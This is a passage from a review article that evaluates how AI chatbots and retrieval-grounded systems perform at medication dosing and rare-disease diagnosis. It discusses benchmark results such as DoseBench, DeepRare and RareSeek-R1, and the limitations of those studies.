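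Kousar and colleagues then repeated the test with additions to the prompt. One was a fixed sheet of facts from the drug labels, which resembles what a grounded system has in front of it after a perfect search. Another was a checklist that reminded the model to check the strength, the earlier doses, the time elapsed and any missing information. The results for the two newest models were:

| Model | Added to the question | Correct | Forbidden doses approved | Ambiguous questions recognised |
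| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Nothing | 62.2% | 22.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Checklist | 30.9% | 0.0% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Drug facts | 65.7% | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Both | 60.4% | 14.9% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | Nothing | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | Checklist | 42.6% | 5.3% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | Drug facts | 67.0% | 14.9% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | Both | 62.2% | 12.3% | 76.2% |

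The drug facts made all eight models more accurate, but the median gain was only 3.7 percentage points, far less than Krohn-Grimberghe gained by adding a calculator's specification to the prompt. This is probably because models can easily get an obscure clinical formula wrong from memory, whereas the limits for paracetamol are widely published online. The models' errors here came mostly from misapplying the limits to the tablets someone had taken over an afternoon, which a better source doesn't correct.

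With the facts supplied, six of the eight models became worse at noticing that a question lacked essential information, and GPT-5.4-mini noticed half as often as before. Perhaps a page of exact limits makes a question look answerable when it isn't. If so, a retrieval-augmented system faces the same risk whenever it finds the right source but the patient's details are incomplete.

The checklist reduced false approvals in every model. With it, GPT-5.4-mini approved no forbidden doses, but it called almost everything ambiguous, so it got 40 of the 42 ambiguous questions right and only about 31 of the other 188. GPT-5.6-terra had a milder tendency to do the same even without the checklist. Of the 114 forbidden doses, it rejected 55, approved 17 and left the rest undecided. Plain accuracy counts "I can't tell" and "yes" as equally wrong answers about a forbidden dose, although "I can't tell" is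 safer for the reader.

An alternative is to let ordinary code apply the rules. Kousar and colleagues tried a simple version that used pattern matching to extract the drug, dose and times from each question. It could process only 38 of the 230 questions and got 13 of those right. Code that applies a rule correctly still gives wrong answers if the details it receives are wrong, so any hybrid system still needs a language model, or a form with boxes to fill in, to supply them.

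Doctors' questions about kidney function involve more drugs and more rules per query. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Scite, a tool for searching research papers, on the discharge medication of 100 patients from a German geriatric hospital, who took an average of 11.4 drugs each. In October 2024, the researchers asked each tool in German and in English whether each patient's doses needed adjusting, and repeated the questions eight days later. They checked the 1,600 answers against a German dosing database and the official product information.

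Their quality score has a maximum of 21 points, including eight for the dose itself and eight for the presence and suitability of references. An answer with a perfect dose and no references can therefore lose more than a third of the points. The prompt asked for sources with links, but the chatbots regularly gave none, and the researchers didn't separately score answers based on retrieved sources. In English, ChatGPT's median score was 76.2%. Gemini did worst, with a median of 42.9% in German, and one of its English answers scored −19.0% after deductions.

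Answers from ChatGPT, Copilot and Scite were lower in quality and potentially more harmful for patients with worse kidney function. The correlations were modest for quality (−0.215 to −0.357) and somewhat stronger for potential harm (0.396 to 0.476). Among patients with severely reduced kidney function, the possible harm averaged "mild" for all four chatbots. But only eight patients were in that group and none had kidney failure, while 67 had normal or slightly reduced function, so the study has the least evidence about the patients for whom dose adjustment matters most. A single pharmacist, who knew which chatbot had written each answer, scored the answers.

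### Dosing where the evidence is thin

Clinicians often disagree about the dosing rule itself. Replacing potassium in hospital patients is routine, but a modest overdose can stop the heart, and the right amount depends on the patient's kidneys, other treatment and heart rhythm. *Don't stop the heart* presents 20 such cases and a set of dosing principles, both written by a panel of clinicians. The 54 other clinicians who reviewed the cases agreed at least somewhat with the recommended management only 66.8% of the time.

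The researchers ran each case through GPT-5-chat three times without the panel's guideline and three times with it in the prompt. The guideline raised accuracy from 45% to 65%, cut errors from 165 to 104 and made the remaining errors less severe. The model did not have to search for the guideline, so, as with the drug facts in DoseBench, this shows roughly what retrieval could achieve if it always found the right page. Even then, about a third of the answers were wrong. The dose was among the items GPT-5-chat got wrong most often, and the model expressed high confidence in every answer.

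Hambrick and colleagues chose harder patients still. Their case series, published in October 2026, tested six tools in the free versions that anyone could use between July and September 2025: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, OpenEvidence and Perplexity. (Two of the investigators had a Copilot subscription through their institutions.) Six investigators each put the same three vignettes to every tool:

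- a 25-year-old woman with sudden kidney failure who had passed no urine for 24 hours, and who needed the antibiotic cefepime
- an 11-year-old boy on continuous dialysis after a bone marrow transplant, who also needed cefepime
- a two-year-old girl weighing 10 kg, on continuous dialysis at a very high flow rate to clear ammonia from her blood, who needed the antibiotic meropenem

In each case, the investigators asked for a dose that would keep the drug's concentration above the level that stops the bacterium *Pseudomonas* from growing, and above four times that level. In the third vignette, they specifically asked for a published model of how the drug behaves in the body. Each time, they then asked the tool to explain its reasoning, but scored only its first answer.

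Before querying the tools, the investigators agreed on an answer key based on the research literature and their own experience as kidney specialists, pharmacologists, pharmacists and an intensive care doctor. They compared the tools' answers with this key and with Lexicomp (now Lexidrug). An answer agreed fully with either one if it had the same dose, interval and infusion time, and partly if only the total daily dose matched. A refusal to give a dose counted as disagreement.

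| Tool | Agreement with the literature | Agreement with Lexicomp | Average spread in daily dose when repeated | Answers with sources, out of 18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenEvidence | 94.3% | 72.3% | 50% | 18 |
| Copilot | 69.3% | 69.3% | 126% | 14 |
| Perplexity | 69.3% | 63.7% | 263% | 15 |
| Claude | 69.3% | 27.7% | 108% | 6 |
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 41.7% | 469% | 14 |
| Gemini | 27.9% | 5.7% | 248% | 6 |

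Each tool produced only 18 scored answers, so OpenEvidence's 94.3% amounts to about 17 out of 18 and Gemini's 27.9% to about five.

The scores depended heavily on the answer key. OpenEvidence led Copilot by 25 percentage points when the key came from the literature and by three when it came from Lexicomp, while Claude went from joint second to second from last. The two keys must therefore recommend different doses for at least some of these patients, so a grounded system that quoted Lexicomp perfectly would have lost marks against the literature key. OpenEvidence searches research papers, which may partly explain why it agreed so well with a panel that had just read such papers.

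To test consistency, each investigator also put the three vignettes to one tool three times, using a new browser session each time. OpenEvidence was the most consistent, with an average of 2.25 identical pairs of answers out of a possible three per vignette, compared with 0.5 for ChatGPT and 0.25 for Claude. The spread in the table is the gap between the lowest and highest daily dose as a percentage of the lowest. OpenEvidence's 50% is the difference between 2 g and 3 g a day. ChatGPT's spread was 469%, so its highest dose was, on average, almost six times its lowest for the same vignette. The largest spread was 1,000%.

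This seems to conflict with the German study, which found no significant difference between overall scores eight days apart. But that study compared averages across groups of patients, which can stay the same while individual doses change. Gemini's scores for the correct dose differed by 16.9% between the two dates for patients on 10 to 14 drugs, which may reflect such changes. Many of the patients probably needed no adjustment either, and a model can easily repeat that answer.

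Every source that OpenEvidence and Perplexity cited was real and suited to the patient's age and condition. Yet Perplexity's doses matched the literature no better than those from Claude, which cited sources in only a third of its answers, and Perplexity's doses varied far more when the investigator repeated the question. Even with the right paper, a model still has to work out the dose, which is difficult when the paper reports how fast a group of children cleared the drug and the question is about a child on a different dialysis setting.

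ChatGPT used equations for the drug's behaviour in the body in 15 of its 18 answers. The investigators judged the choice of equations appropriate every time, but only half of its doses agreed with the literature. OpenEvidence never used such equations. It may have been repeating published dose recommendations, which would suit cases that the literature covers but be less useful for a patient unlike any in the published papers.

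In one answer for the two-year-old, Claude correctly scaled the dialysis flow to the girl's body size and took sensible values from a published model. But it then recommended 320 to 400 mg of meropenem a day, less than half of the 800 to 1,200 mg that the literature supports for her weight. It also gave the rate as 13 to 17 mg per kilogram per hour, ten times the rate that matches this daily dose. A nurse who set the pump by that hourly rate would give her over 3,000 mg a day.

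The other dangerous answers included two in which Copilot recommended 4 to 6 g of cefepime a day for a patient who was passing no urine. Too much cefepime can damage the nervous system. Of all the answers, 98% recommended measuring the drug's level in the blood, which would give a hospital with a fast laboratory a chance to notice such a mistake. Claude acknowledged uncertainty in all 18 of its answers, OpenEvidence in nine and ChatGPT in none. Because Claude expressed the same doubt every time, its caution did not help readers tell which doses were right.

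Hambrick and colleagues present the work as exploratory. Three cases are too few for statistical tests, and another panel might have agreed on a different answer key. Their prompts were also unusually precise, naming the bacterium, its sensitivity to the drug and the dialysis settings. A tired junior doctor would probably give less detail and might get worse answers.

### Why the percentages may not hold for today's products

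The tools in these studies have changed since the tests. The German researchers queried the October 2024 versions and published in 2026. Hambrick and colleagues used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The versions of Copilot and OpenEvidence were undisclosed, so nobody can check whether the product that scored 94.3% is the one clinicians use now.

OpenEvidence's lead over ChatGPT in 2025 may not have lasted. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, researchers at the New York hospital system NYU Langone found that three newer general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) did better than OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. However, that test wasn't about doses, and general models may have seen some public medical exam questions in training.

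*Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Doximity, which sells AI tools to doctors and hospitals, found its new dose-checking tool more accurate than general AI models. *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems* (Landi, 2026) calls the tool DoseCheck and says clinical reliability is a major part of how the company competes. Doximity had an interest in the outcome because it was testing its own product against its rivals', so the result should carry little weight until an independent group reproduces it.

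The number of questions limits what these tests can show about rare, serious errors. A tool that makes no dangerous mistakes in 20 questions could still have a true error rate of one in seven. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 questions with no dangerous answers. DoseBench, the largest set here, has 230. *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?* (2025), which compared three models with 101 nurses, used nine questions.

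Nobody in these studies received a dose that an AI tool had recommended, so the harm ratings are judgments about what could have happened if a clinician had followed the advice. In a hospital, a pharmacist or the ordering software might have stopped the 6 g of cefepime.

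## How does a grounded system get from symptoms to a rare disease?

A doctor can look up a dose by the drug's name, but the search for an undiagnosed rare disease has to start from the patient's signs and symptoms, many of which also occur in hundreds of other conditions. The review *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* puts the average delay before a diagnosis at four to eight years. Most doctors have seen few or no patients with any given rare disease, and two patients with the same disease can look quite different. Gene sequencing helps, but a typical report can list hundreds of candidate variants, and someone has to work out which, if any, explains the illness.

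According to *Reframing AI for Rare Disease Recognition*, most software extracts the findings from the patient's record, maps them to standard terms such as those of the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), and compares them with curated records of diseases. Grounded systems also search for similar patients and published articles, and use a language model to rank the candidate diseases and explain the ranking.

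### Extracting the findings

Billing codes describe unusual findings poorly, so the software has to read the doctors' notes. In *An artificial intelligence framework for end-to-end rare disease phenotyping from clinical notes*, Shyr, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe RARE-PHENIX, which splits notes into pieces of at most 4,026 characters and has a language model mark every phrase that describes a finding. They tested it on 16,357 notes about 143 Vanderbilt University Medical Center patients whose illnesses earlier tests had not explained.

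Reviewers looked at 271 findings that the system had missed and blamed only 3% on the extraction itself. Most of the others were in the notes but worded differently from the reference list. For example, one doctor had written "both feet appear to be small" where the list had "short foot". Shyr and colleagues attribute such misses to the way doctors write, although another doctor would have understood the phrase.

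Models also add or lose details. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports errors of both kinds in its diagnostic system, DeepRare. In one case, a model inferred "sepsis", a dangerous reaction to infection, from "autoinflammatory syndrome", inflammation caused by the immune system without an infection. In another, it dropped "recurrent" from a description of a newborn's low blood sugar. *Enhancing phenotype recognition in clinical notes using large language models* reports that an older model sometimes marked medicines as findings, because "he has sertraline" (an antidepressant) has the same form as "he has red eyes".

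### Mapping findings to HPO terms

The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) has more than 18,000 terms, each with its own code. Short-sightedness, for example, is listed as "Myopia", HP:0000545. The digits are arbitrary, so a language model that works without looking up the code either has memorized it or guesses. A guess will look like a real code but may belong to a different finding or to none.

RARE-PHENIX avoids this by looking the term up. It converts the phrase "near sighted" into a vector, retrieves the ten HPO terms with the most similar vectors, and asks a language model to pick one of them or answer "none". Since all ten candidates come from the HPO, a made-up code can get through only if the model ignores its instructions. RAG-HPO, the system in *Improving Automated Deep Phenotyping Through Large Language Models Using Retrieval Augmented Generation*, works similarly but searches 54,000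 phrases linked to HPO terms, which gives unusual wording a better chance of a match. It returns the 20 closest phrases.

Using the closest term would take less computation, but it causes errors. *A simplified retriever to improve accuracy of phenotype normalizations* gives the example of "absent ankle jerks". The closest HPO term was "Absent knee jerk reflex", with a cosine similarity of 0.96, while the correct "Absent ankle reflexes" scored 0.95. Likewise, "bilateral foot drop" (weakness that stops a patient lifting the front of either foot) was closest to "Bilateral clubfoot", a deformity present from birth. In both cases, GPT-3.5-Turbo picked a suitable term from a list of retrieved terms.

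DeepRare reverses the order by having a language model first rewrite each finding in the style of an HPO term. The software then takes the closest real term, or drops the finding if no term reaches a similarity of 0.8. In a test on about 370 patient records, physicians who did not know which method had produced each list judged DeepRare's list wrong in 13.1% of cases. The error rate was 30.8% when the language model DeepSeek-V3 received a list of retrieved HPO terms and 58.4% when it worked from memory. Zhao and colleagues were testing their own method, but the gap between working from memory and looking terms up is large.

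The cut-off of 0.8 protects only against phrases that resemble nothing in the HPO. Similarity scores from different embedding models aren't directly comparable, but if the knee reflex is the wrong term and scores higher than the ankle reflex, a cut-off can hardly remove it and keep the ankle reflex. The cut-off may also discard a finding so unusual that the HPO has no close term for it, and that finding could be the most useful one.

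### Weighing the findings

Once the patient's findings are HPO terms, software can compare them with the terms listed for each disease. Counting matches would treat seizures, which occur in a great many genetic diseases, as equal to a sign that occurs in only a few. Most methods therefore weight each term by its information content:

$$IC=-\ln\left(\frac{\text{diseases that have the finding}}{\text{all diseases in the database}}\right)$$

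In a database of 8,000 diseases, a sign found in 8 of them (a share of 0.001) scores 6.9, while a sign found in 2,000 (a share of 0.25) scores 1.4. A sign found in every disease would score zero, since it rules nothing out.

One simple program, Base_IC, adds up the scores of the terms that the patient and the disease share. Suppose a child has seizures, developmental delay, intellectual disability and a cardiac rhabdomyoma, a benign heart tumour. Suppose also that, in round numbers, 2,000 of the 8,000 diseases list each of the first three findings and 8 list the tumour. A disease that matches all three common findings scores 4.2. Tuberous sclerosis, a genetic disease that causes seizures and such tumours, scores 8.3 on those two findings alone.

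Five of the common findings together carry as much weight as the tumour, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the shares, and a quarter to the fifth power is about one in a thousand. This assumes that the findings occur independently, but seizures, developmental delay and intellectual disability often occur together, so the sum overstates their combined information.

The weighting also makes one wrongly mapped term expensive. In *A simplified retriever*, the closest HPO term to "pale fundi" (paleness at the back of the eyes) was "Pale eyelashes". Suppose that a child has seizures, developmental delay and pale fundi, and that only 8 diseases list each of the two eye terms. The scores would be:

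| Disease | With the correct term, "Depigmented fundus" | With the wrong term, "Pale eyelashes" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The child's real disease, which lists all three findings | 9.7 | 2.8 |
| An unrelated pigment disorder, which lists pale eyelashes but none of the child's findings | 0 | 6.9 |

The error lowers the right disease's score by 6.9 points and raises a wrong disease's score by the same amount. If the software had confused two common findings, each score would have changed by only 1.4 points.

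Real records contain a lot of noise even when the mapping is right. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, extracted HPO terms from 4,306 records at a children's hospital in Guangzhou. In 55% of the records, at most one term exactly matched the HPO's list for the patient's confirmed disease. Even in the 263 records with more than four matches, the matching terms made up only 14% of the extracted terms.

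Exomiser, a widely used program for ranking genes and diseases, placed the right disease in its top five for 13% of these 263 patients. That rose to 43% when Yang and colleagues removed every term that didn't match the diagnosis. This can't be done for a new patient, whose diagnosis is unknown, so 43% is closer to a ceiling than to a realistic target. Some of the noise may also have come from translating the Chinese records into English before extraction.

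RARE-PHENIX deals with noise by ranking the terms before passing them on. Shyr and colleagues trained a ranking model on lists that clinicians had drawn up for 2,671 patients. One of the model's inputs is how rare each term is across the diseases in OMIM and Orphanet, measured with the same negative logarithm. The share of the top ten terms that also appeared on the clinician's list was 11 to 14 percentage points higher with this ranking than with a random order.

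### Similar patients and genetic variants

A disease's record usually lists every finding that may occur in it, while a case report shows which findings occurred together in one person. DeepRare therefore also searches a bank of 67,795 cases, most of them from published literature. It stores each patient as a list of HPO terms, retrieves the 50 whose vectors are most similar to the new patient's, and reorders them with a reranker trained on PubMed searches. A small language model then gives a yes or no answer on whether each retrieved patient probably has the same disease as the new one. On 153 hospital patients whose diseases were missing from the bank, adding this search to DeepSeek-V3 still raised correct first guesses from 26% to 31%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gain to the search finding diseases with similar signs.

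Some diseases can have the same recorded symptoms. Yang and colleagues give the example of two severe childhood epilepsies, one caused by changes in the gene KCNQ2 and the other by changes in STXBP1. Both cause seizures, developmental delay and intellectual disability, so a child with only these findings would score 4.2 for either disease. A damaging variant in STXBP1 would favor the second.

DeepRare runs Exomiser on the patient's exome, the part of the genome that codes for proteins, to find variants that could cause the disease. Exomiser discards variants that are common in the general population, since these are unlikely to cause a rare disease. It keeps variants that could alter a protein, checks whether they fit a pattern of inheritance, and compares the diseases linked to each gene with the patient's HPO terms. The language model receives only the top-ranked genes. Because the HPO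 terms also affect this ranking, an error in mapping symptoms to them can push the right gene down the list.

### DeepRare: a central model with specialised agents

Zhao and colleagues, mostly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and its hospitals, published DeepRare in *Nature* in February 2026. It combines all these steps and has more than 40 tools. A central language model, DeepSeek-V3 by default, coordinates the work. It has a memory bank, which starts empty and stores what the searches return, so that the system doesn't fetch the same item twice. Six specialised agents work under it:

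- The phenotype extractor turns notes into HPO terms.
- The disease normaliser matches disease names to entries in Orphanet or OMIM.
- The knowledge searcher looks through the web, PubMed, Orphanet, OMIM, Wikipedia and other sources.
- The case searcher finds similar patients.
- The phenotype analyser runs two older diagnostic programs, PhenoBrain and PubCaseFinder, and asks a language model for five guesses of its own.
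- The genotype analyser runs Exomiser.

The older programs are worth including because Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, found that language models had not caught up with traditional rare-disease software.

The knowledge searcher first looks up a new patient's HPO terms and by default takes up to five pages from a source. A small model summarises each page and rejects any that are not medical. The central model reads the summaries, the similar cases and the suggestions from the diagnostic programs, then lists five candidate diseases. If the patient has had sequencing, the central model revises the list using Exomiser's results.

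When several of these tools suggest the same disease, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they all start from the same HPO terms. If the extractor records pale eyelashes, for example, PhenoBrain, PubCaseFinder and the case searcher may all suggest the same pigment disorder. DeepRare partly guards against this by also giving its central model the original notes, which keep the timing and context that HPO terms lose.

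DeepRare then checks its list of candidate diseases. The knowledge searcher looks up each one by name, which can turn up features of the disease that the patient lacks. The central model compares this material with the patient's findings and the similar cases, and marks each candidate correct or incorrect. If it rejects them all, the system starts again and retrieves more pages. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, this loop ends only when at least one candidate survives, so the system cannot end by concluding that none fits. Because the same model proposes and judges the candidates, it may also repeat its mistakes.

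The final answer explains each candidate in a few sentences with numbered references. In one published example, a patient had methylmalonic acid in the blood (a sign of a metabolic disorder), high ammonia and poor muscle tone. DeepRare's first candidate was a form of methylmalonic acidemia that responds to vitamin B12, for which it cited an Orphanet page, an OMIM entry and a similar case. Its second was methylmalonic acidemia in general, so the five candidates were not all distinct diagnoses.

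Before showing its answer, DeepRare tests every web address and removes those that don't respond. This catches many invented links but not irrelevant pages, so ten rare-disease specialists checked the references for 180 cases. They rated 95.4% of the references as reliable and relevant to the diagnosis. The errors they found were invented addresses and pages about the wrong disease. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes HEG-TKG, a system that traces evidence in more detail, for each feature that helps distinguish two diseases. However, someone has to name the two diseases first, whereas DeepRare chooses among thousands.

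DeepRare can cite sound references and still weigh the evidence badly. Specialists reviewed 200 cases in which the right disease was missing from its top five, and found false facts in only 2.5%. In 41%, the reasoning was orderly but gave the wrong findings too much weight. DeepRare sometimes gave more weight to antinuclear antibodies, which occur in many conditions and in some healthy people, than to a very low level of the enzyme alkaline phosphatase, which points to far fewer diseases. The information content formula would probably have favoured the enzyme. DeepRare's central model weighs the evidence as it writes and doesn't calculate such scores itself.

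### Searching a knowledge graph instead

Yang and colleagues trained their model, RareSeek-R1, further on about 149,000 texts about rare diseases, a third of them patient records, so it relies more than DeepRare on what it has learned. It also retrieves facts from a knowledge graph, RareMed-RAG, instead of searching the web as DeepRare does. The graph links diseases, findings, genes and 635,439 genetic variants, using data from Orphanet, OMIM, the HPO, ClinVar and a commercial mutation database.

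The software converts each finding, gene or variant into its standard identifier and writes a query that follows the links from it. A query for STXBP1, for example, returns the diseases linked to that gene. Yang and colleagues rejected vector search because a gene with a similar name may cause a different disease. A query for a common finding can still return many diseases, so the software ranks them by information content and passes the highest-ranked ones to the model.

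This design works best when the patient has a known variant. Among 147 patients with sequencing results, the graph raised the share of correct first guesses by only two percentage points when RareSeek-R1 had the medical record alone, but by about 20 when it also had the variants. A variant is often linked to one gene and a few diseases, whereas seizures are linked to thousands of diseases.

RareSeek-R1 can also read the whole medical record, which contains evidence that the HPO has no terms for. Yang and colleagues give the example of a prescription for sildenafil, a drug for high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, which is a useful clue but is a treatment rather than a sign or symptom. In the typical correctly diagnosed case, 23% of the evidence in the model's reasoning had no HPO term, most often scan results and procedures. When Yang and colleagues gave the model only the extracted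 HPO terms, the share of cases in which its first guess was correct fell from 68% to 19%.

KGRD, a system for children with genetic disorders, combines a knowledge graph with a team of agents (Guo, Shao and colleagues, *KGRD*, July 2026). Luciano's *AI framework improves rare disease diagnosis support in pediatric cases* describes three agents that propose diagnoses from different evidence. GeneAgent starts from the genetic findings, PhenoAgent from the symptoms, and PatientAgent from patients with similar features. A Supervisor Agent compares their proposals and reasoning and decides whether they agree enough or need another round of discussion.

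Unlike DeepRare, KGRD uses a separate Verifier Agent to check how well the graph, the genetic and clinical evidence, and published research support a proposed diagnosis. This should make the system less likely to accept its first diagnosis too readily. But the agents appear to share one underlying language model, so a gap in that model's knowledge could also affect the Verifier. KGRD did better than the same model working alone, though Luciano's report doesn't separate the Verifier's contribution from that of the graph or the other agents.

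## How accurate is grounded diagnosis of rare diseases?

Giving a language model sources and tools makes it better at diagnosing rare diseases, at least on test cases. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, a review that pooled 15 studies and 39,529 cases, reports that the first suggestion was right in 52.5% of cases for systems with such additions and 35.4% for language models alone. The 52.5% figure includes models with extra training on rare diseases, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of retrieval alone.

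The choice of test cases made a bigger difference. Pooled top-1 accuracy was 52.0% on one public benchmark, RareBench, and 21.7% on another, the Phenopacket Store. Diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million make up more than half of the diseases in the Phenopacket Store and less than a third of those in RareBench.

### DeepRare against other methods

Zhao and colleagues tested DeepRare on 6,563 cases covering about 3,000 diseases. In most tests, it received only a patient's HPO terms and had to name five diseases. The table compares DeepRare with its central model, DeepSeek-V3, working alone from the same terms. Top-5 accuracy is the share of cases in which the right disease is among the five.

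| Collection | Where the cases come from | Cases | DeepSeek-V3 alone, top-1 | DeepRare, top-1 | DeepRare, top-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MME | Published papers | 40 | 5.0% | 70.0% | 77.5% |
| LIRICAL | Published papers | 370 | 33.2% | 56.0% | 67.6% |
| DDD | A database of genes and diseases | 2,283 | 34.0% | 43.0% | 56.7% |
| RAMEDIS | Uploads by researchers | 624 | 40.1% | 72.6% | 84.6% |
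| MyGene2 | Uploads by patients | 146 | 20.8% | 72.6% | 76.0% |
| HMS | A clinic in Hannover | 88 | 42.1% | 57.0% | 70.9% |
| MIMIC-IV-Rare | A hospital in Boston | 1,875 | 14.6% | 29.2% | 39.1% |
| Xinhua | A hospital in Shanghai | 975 | 42.4% | 58.3% | 74.4% |

The paper reports that DeepRare's first suggestion was correct in an average of 57.2% of cases across the seven public collections, compared with 33.4% for the next best method, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. This average weights the collections equally, so the 40 MME cases count as much as the 1,875 from Boston. Weighting every case equally gives about 44% for DeepRare and 29% for the best of the other methods, DeepSeek-R1.

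Zhao and colleagues took the DDD cases from Gene2Phenotype, a database that links genes to diseases. The 2,283 records cover 2,150 diseases, so many probably describe a disease rather than a patient. The Boston cases, which come from ordinary discharge summaries, were the hardest. DeepRare's top five diagnoses omitted the correct disease in 61% of them.

Simple retrieval explains little of DeepRare's lead. A basic retrieval system built on DeepSeek-V3 averaged 31.3% on the public collections, about four percentage points more than the model alone, but its top-5 accuracy was lower than the model's (43.6% against 47.2%). The search for similar patients contributed much more, but the reasons for this also raise some doubt about the results.

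### Doctors and the 95.4% figure

Zhao and colleagues also compared DeepRare with five physicians who each had at least ten years' experience with rare diseases. They started with 200 Xinhua cases and dropped 37 that the physicians thought contained too little information. The physicians could use search engines but not AI tools.

DeepRare's first suggestion was right in 64.4% of cases, compared with 54.6% for the physicians. The right disease was among DeepRare's top five suggestions in 78.5% of cases and in the physicians' lists in 65.6%. But both were given only HPO terms, about four in a typical Xinhua case, whereas a specialist in a clinic can also examine the patient, ask about relatives and order a test. The physicians could also list fewer than five diseases when they felt confident, which probably lowered their top-5 score.

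The paper's abstract reports "95.4% agreement" by experts with DeepRare's reasoning chains. This figure comes from the specialists' check of DeepRare's references and does not measure diagnostic accuracy. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* accordingly calls it a reference-accuracy score.

If DeepRare mistakes another disorder for Cornelia de Lange syndrome, a genetic disorder of growth and development, it can still cite a genuine and accurate Orphanet page about that syndrome. Citing pages about the wrong disease did lower the reference score a little, but a system could score 95.4% and still misdiagnose many of its patients.

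### Genetic data and Exomiser

Genetic data improved DeepRare's accuracy more than any change of language model did. For 168 Xinhua patients whose exomes were available, top-1 accuracy rose from 39.9% to 69.1% when DeepRare received sequencing results as well as HPO terms. For 162 patients at a children's hospital in Hunan, it rose from 33.3% to 63.6%.

Much of this gain comes from DeepRare's use of Exomiser. Exomiser alone put the right disease first in 55.9% of the Xinhua cases and 58.0% of the Hunan cases. DeepRare did so for 22 more patients at Xinhua and nine more in Hunan. Genetic testing had confirmed every diagnosis in both groups, so the results don't show how well DeepRare would do for the many genetics-clinic patients whose exomes don't explain their illness.

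Reese and colleagues found that language models still trailed traditional software such as Exomiser, whereas Yang and colleagues found the reverse by a huge margin. The results are easier to reconcile when sorted by what Exomiser received:

| Input to Exomiser | Cases | Exomiser, top-1 | Language model system, top-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HPO terms that software extracted from hospital notes | 4,306 in Guangzhou | 5.7% | 68.4% (RareSeek-R1, reading the full notes) |
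| Curated HPO terms | 1,197 in RareBench | 23.2% | 39.2% (RareSeek-R1) |
| HPO terms and an exome | 168 in Shanghai | 55.9% | 69.1% (DeepRare) |
| HPO terms and an exome | 162 in Hunan | 58.0% | 63.6% (DeepRare) |

The patients differ from row to row, so the table can't isolate the effect of the input. Still, Exomiser does badly on terms that software has extracted from messy notes, and much better when someone has chosen the terms carefully and the patient has had sequencing. On RareBench, Exomiser had the right disease in its top ten about as often as RareSeek-R1 did (57.5% and 57.7%), so a doctor willing to read ten suggestions would gain little from RareSeek-R1, the newer system.

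Yang and colleagues trained RareSeek-R1 partly on records from the same Guangzhou institutions as the test cases, which could have inflated its 68.4% score. But the model did as well on 283 cases from other hospitals (71.9%). GPT-5 reached 57.8% on those cases without special training.

### KGRD and smaller systems

KGRD's gain over its own language model was smaller. According to Luciano, the best version used DeepSeek-V3.1 and gave a clinically useful diagnosis in 81.9% of 420 cases, compared with 73.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 alone, a difference of 35 cases. About 29 of those 35 were among the 270 cases for which the researchers supplied no genetic findings, where KGRD scored 75.2% and the model alone 64.4%. In the 150 cases with genetic findings, the scores were, by subtraction, about 94% for KGRD and 90% for the model alone.

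RareSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern. Its knowledge graph helped far more when the system also had the patient's variants. One likely reason for the difference is that DeepSeek-V3.1 already got nine in ten of the KGRD cases right once it had the genetic findings, leaving little for the graph to add. On cases from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US programme for patients other doctors could not diagnose, the best version of KGRD scored only 34.8%. Several of KGRD's developers are inventors on a related patent application.

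Two smaller projects also found that retrieval helps. *Graph retrieval augmented large language models* describes a knowledge graph built from 509 papers on rare genetic diseases that affect the face. Retrieval from the graph made every model tested more accurate and its answers more consistent between runs. *Integrating Chain-of-Thought and Retrieval Augmented Generation Enhances Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines retrieval with prompts that make the model reason in steps, and reports better diagnosis from clinical notes.

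Accuracy also depends on the quality of the source. *Reframing AI for Rare Disease Recognition* describes disease profiles written by a language model to a fixed template. On six public benchmarks, simple programs using these profiles did better than similar programs using expert-written reports and a strong method based on the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO). Expert-curated records are not always the best material to search, perhaps because they are incomplete.

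### RaDaR, a model that looks nothing up

*A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes RaDaR, a language model trained to diagnose rare diseases without consulting a database. The researchers trained it on 49,170 published case reports and 104,666 synthetic ones. Larger language models wrote the synthetic cases from sets of symptoms that the researchers had simulated with data from Orphanet and the HPO. Because RaDaR learns from these databases only during training, adding a newly described disease would mean training it again.

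On inpatient records from four hospitals in China and Singapore, RaDaR's top-5 accuracy ranged from 48.1% to 84.1%. At the three Chinese hospitals, it beat DeepRare by 21 to 35 percentage points, but RaDaR read the full notes, while DeepRare works mainly from HPO terms. When Chen and colleagues gave RaDaR only the patients' extracted signs and symptoms, its accuracy at Peking Union Medical College Hospital fell from 66.9% to 35.1%, close to DeepRare's 32.2%, and DeepRare was ahead at the other two Chinese hospitals. The details lost in converting notes to HPO terms probably matter more here than whether the system searches a database.

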